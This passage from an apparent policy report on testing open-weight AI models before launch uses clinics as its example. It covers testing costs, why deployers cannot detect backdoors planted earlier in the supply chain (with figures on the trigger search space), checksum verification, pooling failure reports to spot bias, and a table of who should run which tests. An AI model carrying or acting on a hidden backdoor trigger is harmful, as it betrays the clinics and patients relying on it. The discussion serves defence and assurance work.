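The evidence is thin, because none of these studies measures what share of deployers test an open-weight model before launch or what a typical test costs. The pilot's figures on hours are the most useful, but they come from only 17 products. Small companies may also find outside help hard to get. In AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*, a founder of one of the testing firms complains of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" for organisations without deep expertise or large security budgets. The complaint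 is plausible, though his company sells such tests. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) adds that services for assessing AI have developed mainly in advanced economies, so a clinic in Mozambique would probably have more trouble finding a tester than a clinic in Lisbon would.

### What a deployer cannot find out

The clinics cannot tell whether their model would help someone make a biological weapon, because they have no experts like those who tested Inkling for Thinking Machines Lab. They also have little reason to test for this, since an attacker can download the original weights instead of using the clinics' chatbot.

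A deployer's tests are also unlikely to find a backdoor that someone planted earlier in the supply chain. If the trigger is a particular sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possible sequences, and trying them all at a million a day would take about 27 million years. The rule of three does not help, because it only limits how often the model fails on inputs like those tested, and the person who planted the backdoor knows the trigger and can enter it deliberately.

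The clinics can reduce this risk by downloading the weights from the original developer and doing the compression themselves. They can compare the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor introduced through the developer's training data. Restricting the assistant to the logged-in patient's records is more dependable, because it limits the damage even if the model has a backdoor.

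Other harms become visible only across many products. Suppose 500 clinic groups use the same model, which tends to underestimate heart attacks in women, and each group misses about four emergencies a year. If three of one group's four missed cases are women, that could easily be coincidence, since at least three would be women about 31% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. If 1,500 of the 2,000 missed cases across all groups are women, and men and women report emergencies equally often, the model almost certainly has a fault. But nobody will see this unless the clinics report their failures to someone who combines them, such as a health regulator.

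### Who should run which tests

| Test | Who is best placed to run it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons and hacking, including after worst-case fine-tuning | Developer, before release | Needs specialists, and nobody can recall the weights |
| Refusals and accuracy in each supported language and published format | Developer | The results are useful to everyone who downloads the model |
| Loss of safety after fine-tuning, merging or compression | Whoever made the change | They know what they changed and can compare it with the parent |
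| Customers' real questions, tools, guard models and hijacking | Deployer | The results depend on the finished product |
| Patterns of harm across products | Regulator or industry body | No single company has enough cases |

The clinics would still have a lot to do, and some of it would be the same for every clinic in Portugal. IMDA is developing shared benchmarks on Singapore's laws, general facts and standards for harmful content, so that companies there don't each have to write their own. A health ministry could similarly have its nurses label 3,000 emergency messages in Portuguese once. Each clinic could then spend its 100 hours on its own booking system and patients.
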